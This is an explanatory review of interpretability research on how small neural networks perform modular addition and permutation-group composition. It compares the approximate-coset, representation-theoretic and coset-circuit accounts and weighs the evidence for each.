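A network adds the waves instead of applying a cutoff like this, so a candidate's logit falls gradually with its distance from the center. With both waves at strength 1, the correct answer has a logit of 2, but 11 and 49 still get 1.73, because each is one step away at frequency 7 and only eight steps away at frequency 11. "Weighted vote" would therefore be a closer description than "intersection."

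Exact cosets don't necessarily give the correct answer a larger margin over wrong ones. Modulo 91, plain waves of frequencies 7 and 13 give the correct answer a logit of 2 and an answer that is off by 14 a logit of 1.89. The wrong answer scores almost as high because it has the right remainder after division by 7 and is off by one after division by 13. The margin is smaller than in the example modulo 67, where neither frequency shares a factor with the modulus.

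One of the perceptrons that McCracken and colleagues trained modulo 91 shows exact and approximate cosets working together. Its simple neurons use frequencies 35, 25 and 8, and it has a small additional cluster that mixes multiples of 7. Frequency 35 is itself a multiple of 7, so it and the mixed cluster depend only on the remainder after division by 13. Nothing in the network tracks the remainder after division by 7 separately, so it cannot be using the exact theorem. If the correct answer is 10, six other numbers tie with it at frequency 35, and the remaining two frequencies have to break the tie. These are the values if all three waves have strength 1:

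| Candidate | **10** | 23 | 36 | 49 | 62 | 75 | 88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 35 | **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency 8 | **1** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 25 | **1** | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | **3** | 0.72 | 1.40 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 1.40 | 0.72 |

On these seven numbers, frequencies 8 and 25 act like two ordinary waves modulo 7. They play the role that frequency 13 would play under the exact theorem, although neither shares a factor with 91.

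### Where the neurons activate

McCracken and colleagues prove that a simple neuron in the first layer activates on an approximate coset that contains the correct answer, because its preactivation is concentrated on approximate cosets that contain a and b. Neurons in later layers activate on linear combinations of approximate cosets.

If a is a few steps from the neuron's preferred input s and b is a few steps from its preferred input t, then a + b is a few steps from s + t, where the output weight peaks. For example, a neuron with frequency 11 modulo 67, s = 10 and t = 20 has a preactivation of 1.98 out of a possible 2 for the inputs 16 and 32, which are one and two steps away. The correct answer, 48, is three steps from 30, and its output weight is 0.96 of the maximum. This neuron still contributes slightly more to the output for 30 than for 48, and 48 gets the highest total only after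 the network adds in neurons with other phases.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds. The same neuron also activates, barely, for the inputs 10 and 23. 10 matches s exactly and 23 is as far from t as possible, so the preactivation is 1 − 0.999 = 0.001. The correct answer is 33, where the output weight is close to its lowest value. The activation is too small to do any harm, but a run centered on 30 with steps of 61 must contain all 67 numbers to reach 33. The definition allows runs of that length, so the theorem is true of this neuron but excludes nothing.

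The statement about later layers is weaker still. Each later neuron receives a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs, so whenever the first layer has simple neurons, the later neuron responds to a combination of approximate cosets, no matter what it computes.

### How many frequencies are enough?

A second theorem estimates how many frequencies m a network needs for a reasonable margin. It models the logit of a candidate answer c as

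h(c) = Σ cos(2πf(c − a − b)/n),

with one term for each of the m frequencies. The correct answer has a logit of m. Choose a probability of success ρ and a fraction δ, both between 0 and 1. If

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ, every wrong answer is more than δm below the correct one.

For ρ = 0.5, the second logarithm is zero, and with δ = 0.1, the denominator is about 2.45. For n = 59, the condition is m > 3.3, so four frequencies are enough for an even chance of a margin above 0.4. For n = 5,900, the condition is m > 7.1, so eight are enough. A modulus 100 times as large needs only about four more frequencies because the required number grows with the logarithm of n.

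The result assumes that all neurons are simple, that every frequency contributes a wave of equal strength that peaks at the correct answer, and that the frequencies are independent random draws. The proof also relies on approximations, and McCracken and colleagues call part of it a heuristic. They replace each cosine with a parabola, which slightly overstates the margin, and they estimate the share of bad frequency choices by adding up the volumes of balls. They then simplify the result with Stirling's approximation for large factorials, which is very rough when m is small but makes the estimate more conservative. Without this simplification, the estimated chance of success for n = 59 with four frequencies is about 94% instead of 50%.

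The theorem also gives only a sufficient condition, so it does not show that a network with fewer frequencies must fail. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* suggests that such a network need not fail, since the paper's proof about wide ReLU layers holds for any choice of nonzero frequencies, even if all neurons have the same one.

McCracken and colleagues compare the formula with trained networks by choosing ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.156, which reduces it to m > ln n. For n = 91, that gives 4.5. In 100,000 perceptrons trained modulo 91, each of the 45 frequencies occurred about 10,000 times, an average of 4.5 per network. The match is less impressive than it looks because the prediction depends heavily on δ. The formula gives 3.7 with δ = 0.1 and 10.8 with δ = 0.5, and the researchers write that it is unclear which values best describe a real network.

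The frequencies in a trained network also aren't independent of each other. Modulo 91, a perceptron with frequency 2 is less likely than usual to also have frequency 1 or 4. McCracken and colleagues think training produces such combinations less often because their waves overlap at wrong answers. They compare this to the exact theorem's requirement that the divisors have no common factor.

### What the trained networks contain

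The growth with n is easier to test than any single count. McCracken and colleagues trained perceptrons with 21 different moduli from 3 to 4,999, and both types of transformer with moduli from 7 to 4,013. The moduli included primes, powers of 2 and numbers with many factors. A logarithmic curve closely fitted the number of frequencies in all three architectures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues add that the curves for the two types of transformer have nearly identical constants.

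However, other settings changed along with the modulus. Between the smallest and largest perceptrons, the number of neurons rose from 24 to almost 40,000, and the weight-decay setting fell by a factor of 10,000. McCracken and colleagues found in separate experiments that wider and deeper networks use fewer frequencies, and they don't fully understand how the settings affect the number of frequencies. The modulus experiment is therefore good evidence that these networks can work with far fewer than n/2 frequencies, but weaker evidence that the modulus alone produces the logarithmic curve.

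These counts also conflict with *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), which describes the pattern across modular addition studies as a single two-dimensional circle with the numbers in their ordinary order. That description fits any one frequency after the numbers are remapped, but not a network that uses several frequencies.

McCracken and colleagues used their replacement test, which swaps neurons for fitted formulas, to check whether simple neurons are an adequate description. They ran it on ten networks for each combination of learning rate and weight decay, with one to four layers. A combination passed only if all ten networks still got every sum right after the swap.

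In perceptrons, formulas made only of first-degree waves passed this test over a large part of the grid. Each first-layer neuron had one frequency, and later neurons had a sum of waves at the first layer's frequencies. Transformers also passed, but they needed a richer formula. The simple-neuron model fitted their first layer with a high R², but many neurons in deeper layers contained second-degree waves in a + b, either alone or mixed with waves in a and b. Neither first-degree nor second-degree waves alone were enough to keep the accuracy at 100%. In two-layer transformers, first-degree waves gave the best fit for almost all second-layer neurons only in a small corner of the grid, where the settings were most favorable.

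Even with five frequencies, the richer formula has only about 30 adjustable numbers to fit a table of 3,481 entries, so a good fit is still informative. But this description of deeper layers is consistent with two different mechanisms, one that keeps a and b as separate waves and another that has already combined them.

McCracken and colleagues suggest that the repeated first-degree waves in deeper layers serve as an error-correcting code. Deeper networks had lower loss and wider margins although they used fewer frequencies, which might happen if later layers recompute and add to what earlier layers found. Such codes can be built from the exact Chinese remainder theorem. In *Chinese Remaindering with Errors*, Goldreich, Ron and Sudan (1999) use more remainders than are needed to identify a number, so that it can be recovered even if some of them are wrong. That the networks correct errors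 remains a conjecture, because McCracken and colleagues did not introduce errors in one layer and check whether the next layer repaired them.

### Do networks prefer exact cosets?

The scheme is named after the Chinese Remainder Theorem, so it would be more convincing if networks used exact cosets where they exist. McCracken and colleagues trained 5,000 networks modulo 66, with one or four hidden layers, and found that all architectures learned frequencies with exact cosets more often than other frequencies. They call this strong evidence that networks try to learn something like the theorem.

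The 100,000 perceptrons trained on addition modulo 91 showed no such preference. All frequencies were about equally common, including 7, 13 and their multiples, as they were for the prime modulus 89. The researchers call this strong evidence too, on the grounds that networks learn the same thing for prime and composite moduli.

A scheme that permits both exact and approximate cosets is compatible with both results, but it cannot predict both. If a preference modulo 66 supports the comparison with the exact theorem, the lack of a preference modulo 91 should count against that comparison.

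The size of the cosets might explain the difference. Modulo 66, frequency 33 has only two positions, so it sorts numbers into even and odd, and frequency 22 has only three, so it sorts them by their remainder after division by 3. When perceptrons learned one of these frequencies, they used substantially fewer neurons for it, and the simple-neuron formula fitted better. Modulo 91, every frequency has at least seven positions, so the benefit may be smaller. McCracken and colleagues found that some exact cosets modulo 66 are more common than others, and they leave the reason open. If coset size is the reason, networks favor waves that need fewer neurons, and they would do so whether or not the Chinese Remainder Theorem is a good model of the whole computation.

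### Networks that use every frequency

Perceptrons with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs are an exception to the logarithmic rule. They learn all ⌊n/2⌋ frequencies (n/2 rounded down). For n = 59 that is 29, compared with a handful in the other architectures.

McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a second hidden layer or a learned embedding removes the exception. They compared the versions for moduli from 59 to 66, with 1,024 neurons per layer and the same learning rate and weight decay, so the architecture is the likely cause here. They do not know why it happens. The earlier transformers all had learned embeddings, which would explain why they used few frequencies despite having only one hidden layer.

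Maximum-margin theory gives a reason for some networks to use every frequency, but these networks only partly fit the algorithm that McCracken and colleagues propose. In that algorithm, a network uses random frequencies, and their number grows with log n. Each frequency has neurons that pick out approximate cosets of the answer. The exceptional networks have suitable neurons but far too many frequencies: at n = 4,999 they would have 2,499, while ln n is about 8.5. In the abstract of their conference version, McCracken and colleagues claim that the approximate theorem applies universally to perceptrons and transformers, but they limit the logarithmic count to networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer. The universal claim can hold only if the logarithmic count is not part of the shared algorithm.

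Without the count, another description fits these networks at least as well. He, Wang and colleagues found that when a network with one hidden layer has more neurons than necessary, its phases become symmetric and its frequencies become diverse during training. Together, these two conditions let the network compute a flawed approximation of an indicator function, which singles out the correct answer. A perfect indicator needs every frequency at equal strength, so it is natural to describe a network with all the frequencies as building one. For this part of their study, He and colleagues trained without weight decay and on every pair of inputs, so these networks never had to answer an unseen sum.

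### Does "approximate coset" add anything?

A single wave is positive on one continuous stretch of its circle, and an approximate coset is defined as a stretch of that circle. So every neuron whose response to an input is a single wave is active on an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that all sinusoidal functions satisfy the theorem, and that its proof is simple because the definition is so powerful. They say they spent most of the paper showing that the neurons are sinusoidal.

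The term "approximate coset" still has meaning, because only 2,211 of the about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 33 of the numbers modulo 67 are runs with a constant step. A neuron that responded to an arbitrary set of inputs would almost certainly fail the test. But once an experimenter has shown that a neuron follows a wave, learning that it is active on an approximate coset adds nothing.

The term can also apply to neurons that are not simple. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) constructs idealized perceptrons for modular addition, some with square waves in place of cosines. It proves that all of them almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the hidden layer grows. A square wave jumps between two values, one for each half of the circle. It is positive on the same approximate coset as a cosine with the same frequency and phase, but the best-fitting cosine explains only about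 81% of its variance. Square-wave neurons would therefore not fit the simple-neuron model, but they would fit the claim about approximate cosets. The same is true of the few neurons McCracken and colleagues found whose frequencies are half a whole number. These neurons don't fit earlier theoretical models, which assumed whole-number frequencies, but the researchers count them as further examples of approximate cosets.

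A network that did ordinary arithmetic makes the problem plainer. Three ReLU neurons can add two numbers and subtract n when the sum is too large:

x = ReLU(a + b) − n · ReLU(a + b − n + 1) + n · ReLU(a + b − n).

For 3 + 6 modulo 7, this gives 9 − 21 + 14 = 2. The output layer can then give each candidate c the logit 2cx − c², which is highest at c = x. This network is always right and uses no circles. Yet for any fixed b, each neuron is active on a run of consecutive values of a, which is an approximate coset with step size 1.

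The simple-neuron model does exclude this network, since its preactivations are straight lines with no dominant frequency. A working network could therefore have failed to follow the proposal, and the experiments would have detected the failure. The proposal's testable claims concern the wave shape of the preactivations, the match between a neuron's input phases and its output phase, and the way the frequencies add up.

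### What would count against it?

An accurate network of one of the standard types would refute the universal claim if its first-layer neurons had no dominant frequency and replacing them with wave formulas reduced its accuracy. In the settings that McCracken and colleagues searched, networks that passed this replacement test were common, but some combinations of settings failed, meaning that the formulas did not fully capture at least one network in each. The cause might be an imperfect fit, a few mixed-frequency neurons or a different mechanism, and the test cannot distinguish between these. Examining those networks would be a more demanding test of universality than finding more networks that pass.

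For deep networks and those with learned embeddings, the claim that the number of frequencies grows logarithmically with n could be false even if the other claims are true. It would be refuted if the number kept growing in proportion to n when width and weight decay were set by a fixed rule.

It is hard to think of a result that would refute the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem without also refuting the claim that the networks use waves. Nanda and colleagues' sum of cosines predicts the same logits whether it is described as adding up scores or as intersecting approximate cosets. The coset description would have gained support if networks had consistently tended to learn exact cosets, but the experiments modulo 66 and 91 gave conflicting results on this.

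### Which universality does it support?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that their findings restore the universality hypothesis for modular addition. The evidence supports what Chughtai and colleagues call the weak form of that hypothesis. The networks share a first layer of mostly simple neurons, grouped into clusters by frequency. But networks with the same architecture and different random seeds learn different frequencies, and the phases within a cluster also vary. McCracken and colleagues report that the phases of a perceptron's cluster are evenly spread only about half the time and look much more random otherwise. Architectures also differ in how many frequencies they use and in whether their deeper layers contain waves in a + b.

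This weak universality is a substantial result for networks whose inputs are unlabeled symbols, and the evidence for it now covers more architectures, depths and moduli than the original studies did. McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets. In support, *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) reports neurons that activate only on coset structures in one more family of groups.

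## Do networks use the same method for permutations and other groups?

Modular addition belongs to a family of tasks, one for every finite group, so researchers can change the task while keeping the architecture and training the same. This is why Chughtai and colleagues used groups for their 2023 test of universality. They proposed one algorithm for all finite groups, with modular addition as a special case. Mathematicians had already classified the features this algorithm might use for a given group, so the researchers could list them all and check which ones each network had learned.

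### Permutations as matrices

Their main example was S₅, the group of all 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. Combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other, and ab means b first, then a. Unlike in addition, the order matters. If b swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, and a swaps those in places 2 and 3, then ab moves the object in place 1 to place 3, while ba moves it to place 2. Chughtai and colleagues regard permutation groups as in some sense the most fundamental, since every finite group has the same structure as a subgroup of one of them.

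The network trains on 40% of the 14,400 ordered pairs of permutations. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) points out that, in the same set-up, the remaining 8,640 pairs are new combinations of permutations that already appear in the training pairs.

A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

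The rotation matrices behind modular addition are one example. At frequency f, the matrix for the number a has rows (cos α, −sin α) and (sin α, cos α), where α is the angle of a on the circle.

An obvious way to represent a permutation in S₅ is with the 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones that reorders five numbers the way the permutation reorders five objects. This representation has a redundant part, because reordering numbers never changes their sum. Restricting it to lists of five numbers that add up to zero removes that part. Four of the numbers then determine the fifth, so 4 × 4 matrices are enough. These matrices form the standard representation, which is irreducible, meaning that no smaller part of the space stays separate from the rest under all 120 matrices.

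The sign representation, which is simpler still, assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to those made of an odd number. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, including the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every permutation and is useless to a network.

The character of a representation is the trace of its matrix, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a d × d representation of a finite group, the trace is never more than d, and it equals d only for the identity matrix. For example, the character of a rotation by α is 2cos α, which is highest when α is zero.

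### Group composition via representations

Chughtai and colleagues call their algorithm group composition via representations. It has three steps:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. The output layer multiplies the result by ρ(c⁻¹) for each candidate c and takes the trace. The logit is the character of abc⁻¹.

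If c = ab, then abc⁻¹ is the identity and the character is at its maximum. If the representation is faithful, meaning it gives every element a different matrix, no other c reaches that maximum. A network can run the algorithm with several irreducible representations in parallel and add their logits.

For modular addition, the trace in step 3 is 2cos(α + β − γ). Apart from the factor of 2, this is the formula Nanda and colleagues found, and their key frequencies are a choice of irreducible representations. If the modulus n is even, the group also has a sign representation, which separates even from odd numbers and corresponds to the frequency n/2.

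The standard representation of S₅ has an equally simple interpretation. A candidate's score is the number of objects that it sends to the same place as ab does, minus one. These are some of the scores for the two swaps above:

| Candidate c | Where c sends objects 1 to 5 | Objects sent to the right place | Standard | Sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ab** | 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | **5** |
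| a | 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| ba | 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Identity | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversal | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

No wrong answer can send exactly four objects to the right place, because the fifth would then have only one place left to go. The closest wrong answers get three right and score 2, half the correct answer's score. They differ from ab by a single swap, so they have the wrong sign, and adding the sign representation lowers their score to 1. The highest score for any wrong answer is then 2, and the margin grows from 2 to 3.

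So combining representations helps in the same way as combining frequencies, but a network needs fewer representations. The standard representation alone separates the correct answer from wrong answers far better than a single frequency does in addition modulo 113.

### The evidence from one network

The main network was a perceptron with separate embeddings for a and b and one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons. Chughtai and colleagues trained it for 250,000 epochs, then compared its logits with the character of each representation across all 1.7 million combinations of a, b and c. Their measure, logit similarity, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. It was 0.767 for the standard representation, 0.509 for the sign representation and 0 for all the others.

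Characters of different irreducible representations are uncorrelated, so the squares of these similarities can be added to show that the two characters together explain 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The similarities also imply that the sign representation is about two-thirds as strong as the standard one in this network, when half as strong would be enough for the full margin of 3.

The weights were just as sparse. Each input embedding had only 17 independent directions out of a possible 120, 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 matrices and one for the sign. The same directions accounted for about 94% of the output weights. The neurons also split cleanly into 119 for the standard representation, seven for the sign and two that were always inactive. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, later proved that each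 neuron settles on a single irreducible representation in networks that square their preactivations and train on the whole table.

Chughtai and colleagues could trace the whole calculation for the sign neurons. If s and t are the signs of a and b, then

ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st.

The first two terms are active when the signs agree and the last two when they differ. The trained network had two neurons for each of three of these terms and one for the fourth. Their output weights favored even or odd candidates accordingly. (The paper's own formula adds all four terms, which would give a constant, but the output weights it describes have the signs shown here.)

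They did not trace the multiplication of 4 × 4 matrices in the same way. They gave a ReLU formula that multiplies numbers equal to −1, 0 or 1, and expected the network to do something similar but more efficient. Their evidence for this step is the neurons' activity. In the standard neurons, ρ(ab) explained 11.3% of the variance, ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately explained 76.7%, and neither explained the other 12.1%. The product's share was also small in the other groups they studied, including the cyclic ones, where it averaged between 8% and 17%.

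They could also recover the matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden layer with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. This test can show that a network has learned a representation, but not that it multiplies matrices. They first kept only the part of the activity that varies with the entries of ρ(ab), and then changed coordinates to turn it into those entries. If that part has all 16 independent directions, a suitable change of coordinates always exists, whatever calculation produced the activity.

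The ablations provide causal evidence that the network depends on these components:

| Change to the network | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace the neurons' activity with the entries of ρ(ab) | 7.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove ρ(ab) for the sign from the neurons | 0.0009 |
| Remove ρ(ab) for the standard representation from the neurons | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign character from the logits | 0.0006 |
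| Remove the standard character from the logits | 7.23 |
| Remove both characters from the logits | 7.60 |

A network that gave all 120 answers equal probability would have a loss of about 4.79, so without the standard representation the network does worse than guessing. Without the sign representation, the loss is hundreds of times higher than before but still very small. The sign representation cannot solve the task alone, because it leaves 60 candidates tied, but it raises the probability the network gives to answers that the standard representation already gets right. Removing the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) from the neurons did not change the loss, although those directions account for most of the neurons' activity.

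### Seven groups and two architectures

Chughtai and colleagues then trained perceptrons and one-layer transformers on seven groups, with four random seeds for each combination, or 56 networks in total. Besides S₅, the groups were addition modulo 113 and 118 (C₁₁₃ and C₁₁₈), the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides (D₅₉ and D₆₁), the permutations of six objects (S₆) and the even permutations of five (A₅).

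| Group | Elements | Representations per perceptron | Representations per transformer | Logit variance explained, perceptrons | Logit variance explained, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁₁₃ | 113 | 10–15 | 3–4 | 93–98% | 95–98% |
| C₁₁₈ | 118 | 11–12 | 3–5 | 97–98% | 97–99% |
| D₅₉ | 118 | 9–12 | 3–5 | 49–57% | 46–68% |
| D₆₁ | 122 | 11–15 | 3–9 | 50–55% | 41–59% |
| S₅ | 120 | 2–4 | 2 | 39–85% | 59–73% |
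| S₆ | 720 | 3–5 | 1–2 | 35–64% | 45–66% |
| A₅ | 60 | 3–4 | 1–3 | 44–51% | 25–63% |

For every group, a few irreducible representations accounted for nearly all of the variance in the embeddings and, on average, more than 93% of the variance in the output weights. When Chughtai and colleagues removed ρ(ab) from the neurons, all 56 networks did worse than guessing, even on their training examples. They concluded from these results that all the networks use the same algorithm.

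The formula fits the logits much less closely outside the cyclic groups. The 84.8% for the main S₅ network is the best for any non-cyclic group, and the next best is 73.5%. Chughtai and colleagues do not count this against their explanation, arguing that ReLU neurons can only approximate a matrix product and that the output layer also picks up some of the by-products. They suspect that special properties of the Fourier transform keep the logits cleaner in cyclic groups.

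If the rest of the activity is a by-product, a network should still work without it. In all 20 perceptrons trained on non-cyclic groups, the loss fell when the researchers kept only the ρ(ab) part of the neurons' activity. In one S₅ perceptron, it fell from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, even though the characters explained only 39% of the variance in the logits. The result was less consistent in transformers. The loss stayed below 0.04 in 26 of the 28, but it rose from nearly zero to 0.38 in one trained on D₆₁ and to 1.01 in one trained on C₁₁₈. Those two networks must depend on something the restriction removed, perhaps representations too weak for the researchers to have counted.

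### Different seeds, different representations

The networks used features from the same family, but the selection varied between networks. Two of the four S₅ perceptrons used only the sign and standard representations. A third also used one of the two five-dimensional representations, and the fourth added the other five-dimensional representation and standard-sign. Standard-sign is a four-dimensional representation formed by multiplying the standard matrices by the sign. Two of the S₅ transformers used the sign and standard representations, and the other two used sign and standard-sign.

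This variation is stronger evidence against strong universality than the variation in frequencies between modular addition networks. With a prime modulus, remapping can turn any frequency into any other, but no relabeling of S₅ that preserves its composition table turns one irreducible representation into another. S₆ does have such a relabeling, which exchanges its standard representation with another five-dimensional one.

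To see how often each representation occurs, Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 S₅ perceptrons that differed only in their random seeds:

| Representation | Size of matrices | Score of the correct answer | Highest score of a wrong answer | How often networks learned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 | Among the two most common |
| Standard | 4 × 4 | 4 | 2 | Among the two most common |
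| Standard-sign | 4 × 4 | 4 | 1 | Less often |
| First five-dimensional | 5 × 5 | 5 | 1 | Less often |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 × 5 | 5 | 1 | Less often |
| Six-dimensional | 6 × 6 | 6 | 1 | Never |

Most networks used two representations, typically the sign and standard ones, but some used more.

The researchers had expected networks to prefer simpler representations, meaning those with smaller matrices. The smallest faithful representations of S₅ are the two four-dimensional ones, so they predicted that networks would learn one of those and nothing larger. Instead, networks commonly learned five-dimensional ones. They also learned the standard representation more often than standard-sign, although their matrices are the same size and standard-sign performs better for the same total weight. Standard-sign may perform better because, in the scores above, it has a margin of 3 by itself,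 while the standard representation has only 2. This advantage may matter less in practice, because adding the sign raises the standard representation's margin to 3 but doesn't change that of standard-sign.

Margins don't predict the choice either. The six-dimensional representation has the widest margin, but none of the 50 networks learned it. Larger matrices have more entries to store and multiply, and Chughtai and colleagues left open how networks balance the extra storage and computation against better performance. They saw a rough tendency toward smaller representations.

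The order of learning was only partly predictable. Networks consistently learned the sign representation first, at around epoch 250 in the main network, which took until about epoch 50,000 to learn the standard representation. After the sign, the order did not strictly follow the size of the representations. One S₆ perceptron learned a five-dimensional representation before standard-sign, and another learned the same two in the opposite order. The order can also affect when a network generalizes. In one S₅ run, the loss on unseen pairs fell once the network learned the standard representation, leveled off while a five-dimensional one formed, and then fell again.

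Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than perceptrons, although they had more parameters. Width seemed to matter less than architecture. When Chughtai and colleagues repeated the S₅ experiment with 32 to 256 hidden neurons, they saw no noticeable effect on which representations networks learned, although the smaller networks often failed to generalize. Some small networks that did generalize dropped the sign representation late in training, freeing capacity for a larger one.

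*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, still lists the choice of representations as unsolved. Levine asks for a theorem that gives the probability of each choice from the network's width and the strength of weight decay, and offers the tables of Chughtai and colleagues as the data the theorem should explain.

### A periodic table of features

Chughtai and colleagues favored weak over strong universality because their algorithm described networks across all seven groups and both architectures, while the choice, number and order of representations varied even when only the random seed changed. Examining only the main S₅ network would have revealed just two of the six useful representations.

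Chughtai and colleagues still thought that researchers might be able to compile a "periodic table" of universal features for real tasks. It would list the features that networks can learn for a task, and researchers would then check which of them a particular network uses. Building it would require examining many networks, which Chughtai and colleagues also recommended as a routine check on any explanation based on one model. They suggested starting with MultiBERTs, a set of language models that differ mainly in their random seeds.

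Group theory made this much easier for S₅ than it would be for language. The squares of the sizes of its irreducible representations, including the trivial one, add up to 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120, the number of elements, so the list must be complete. It includes a six-dimensional representation that none of the 50 networks learned. Researchers have no comparable theory for language, so they could not tell from a set of trained models whether a similar list for language was complete.

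A table of representations would also not show how networks use them. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) soon disputed the proposal that networks multiply matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, they repeated the experiments on S₅ and S₆ and concluded that the networks track cosets instead.

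## Do permutation networks multiply matrices or track cosets?

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. In their account, hidden-layer neurons check simple properties of the answer, such as whether the combined permutation sends 1 to 5, and the output layer picks the permutation that fits all the results. The permutations that share such a property form a coset, so Stander and colleagues call this a coset circuit.

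### Neurons for even and odd

The simplest coset circuit tracks whether the answer is even or odd. The even permutations of five objects form a subgroup of S₅, and the odd permutations form its only other coset. Suppose a neuron takes the sign of the left permutation (1 for even, −1 for odd) and subtracts the sign of the right one:

| Left | Right | Product | Preactivation | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
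| Even | Even | Even | 0 | 0 |
| Even | Odd | Odd | 2 | 2 |
| Odd | Even | Odd | −2 | 0 |
| Odd | Odd | Even | 0 | 0 |

The neuron fires only when the left permutation is even and the right one is odd. (The paper's diagram shows this correctly, but its numbered list of cases swaps the two odd products.) If the neuron fires, the product is odd. If it doesn't fire, the product is odd in one of three equally common cases, because the ReLU turns −2 into 0. A second neuron with both signs reversed fires in exactly that case, so the two together distinguish odd products from even ones. Every network in the study had at least two sign neurons.

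The two accounts agree on this part of the network. The matrices of the sign representation are single numbers, so multiplying them is the same calculation as finding the right coset.

### A neuron that tests one fact

Other subgroups of S₅ are less convenient. For example, the cosets of H₁, the 24 permutations that leave 1 in place, can sort permutations by where they send 1. If one permutation sends 1 to 2 and the next sends 1 to 4, we don't know where the two together send 1, because that depends on where the second sends 2.

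The networks get around this by sorting the two inputs differently. When the order of multiplication matters, a subgroup has two kinds of coset, one from multiplying on the left and one from multiplying on the right. One kind groups permutations by where they send a given place, and the other by which place they send to a given destination.

Stander and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that combines H₁ and H₅. The example is easiest to follow if the left permutation acts first, the reverse of the order used so far. The left permutation sends 1 to some middle place, and the right permutation sends some middle place to 5. The neuron adds one value for each:

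| Middle place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left value, if the left permutation sends 1 here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right value, if the right permutation sends this place to 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two values cancel exactly when both permutations use the same middle place, which means that the product sends 1 to 5. For example, if the left permutation sends 1 to 4 and the right one sends 4 to 5, the values are −2 and 2. If the left permutation sends 1 to 2 instead, the values are 2 and 2, and the neuron fires with strength 4. (If the right permutation acts first, as in the paper's own definition of a product, the same neuron tests whether the product sends 5 to 1.)

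If the neuron fires, the product therefore doesn't send 1 to 5, but if the neuron is silent, the product may or may not. Of the 25 equally common combinations of middle places, five have a total of zero, ten have a positive total and ten have a negative total, which the ReLU turns into 0. The neuron is therefore silent for 15 combinations, and the product sends 1 to 5 in only five of them. A second neuron with the signs of all the values reversed fires for the ten negative totals, so both neurons are silent only when the product sends 1 to 5.

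### From 25 facts to one permutation

There are 25 facts of this kind, one for each pair of starting place and destination. Every permutation satisfies exactly five of them, and no two permutations satisfy the same five.

Suppose the product sends 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 3, 1, 2, 4 and 5. The detectors for those five facts stay inactive and the other 20 fire. Each active detector lowers the logits of the candidates for which its fact is true. The identity agrees with the product about 4 and 5 but not about 1, 2 and 3, so three active detectors lower its logit, while none lower the logit of the correct answer.

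If all active detectors had the same strength, a candidate's logit would be minus the number of places it sends to the wrong destination. The character of the standard representation is the number of correct destinations minus 1, so this logit always equals the character minus 4. In their ideal forms, the two mechanisms therefore give the same logits up to a constant. The correlation between logits and characters was central to the case for matrix multiplication, but it can't show which mechanism a network uses. Stander and colleagues also show why a count of shared cosets can correlate with a representation's character when the subgroup's coset functions involve only that representation and the trivial one.

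Other subgroups can play the same role if the network has enough neurons. Stander and colleagues first noticed the pattern in a neuron that used F₂₀, a subgroup of 20 permutations with six cosets. The mix of subgroups varied with the random seed. Every network had at least a few neurons for subgroups that, like H₁, fix one place, and networks that relied mainly on one type of subgroup generally relied on this type. Many others combined several types, with only one or two neurons for some of them. Under this account, too, networks share a general method but differ in the features they use.

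### How closely neurons follow cosets

A neuron's preactivation is the sum of a left part and a right part, and each part assigns one number to every permutation. To find the matching subgroup, Stander and colleagues defined the coset concentration of such a function f on a subgroup H:

C_H(f) = (sum over all cosets of the variance of f within the coset) / (variance of f over the whole group).

The result is 0 if f is constant on each coset. The formula sums over the cosets instead of averaging, so a function unrelated to H scores roughly the number of cosets. S₅ has 156 subgroups and S₆ has 1,455, few enough that the researchers could try every one and keep the lowest score.

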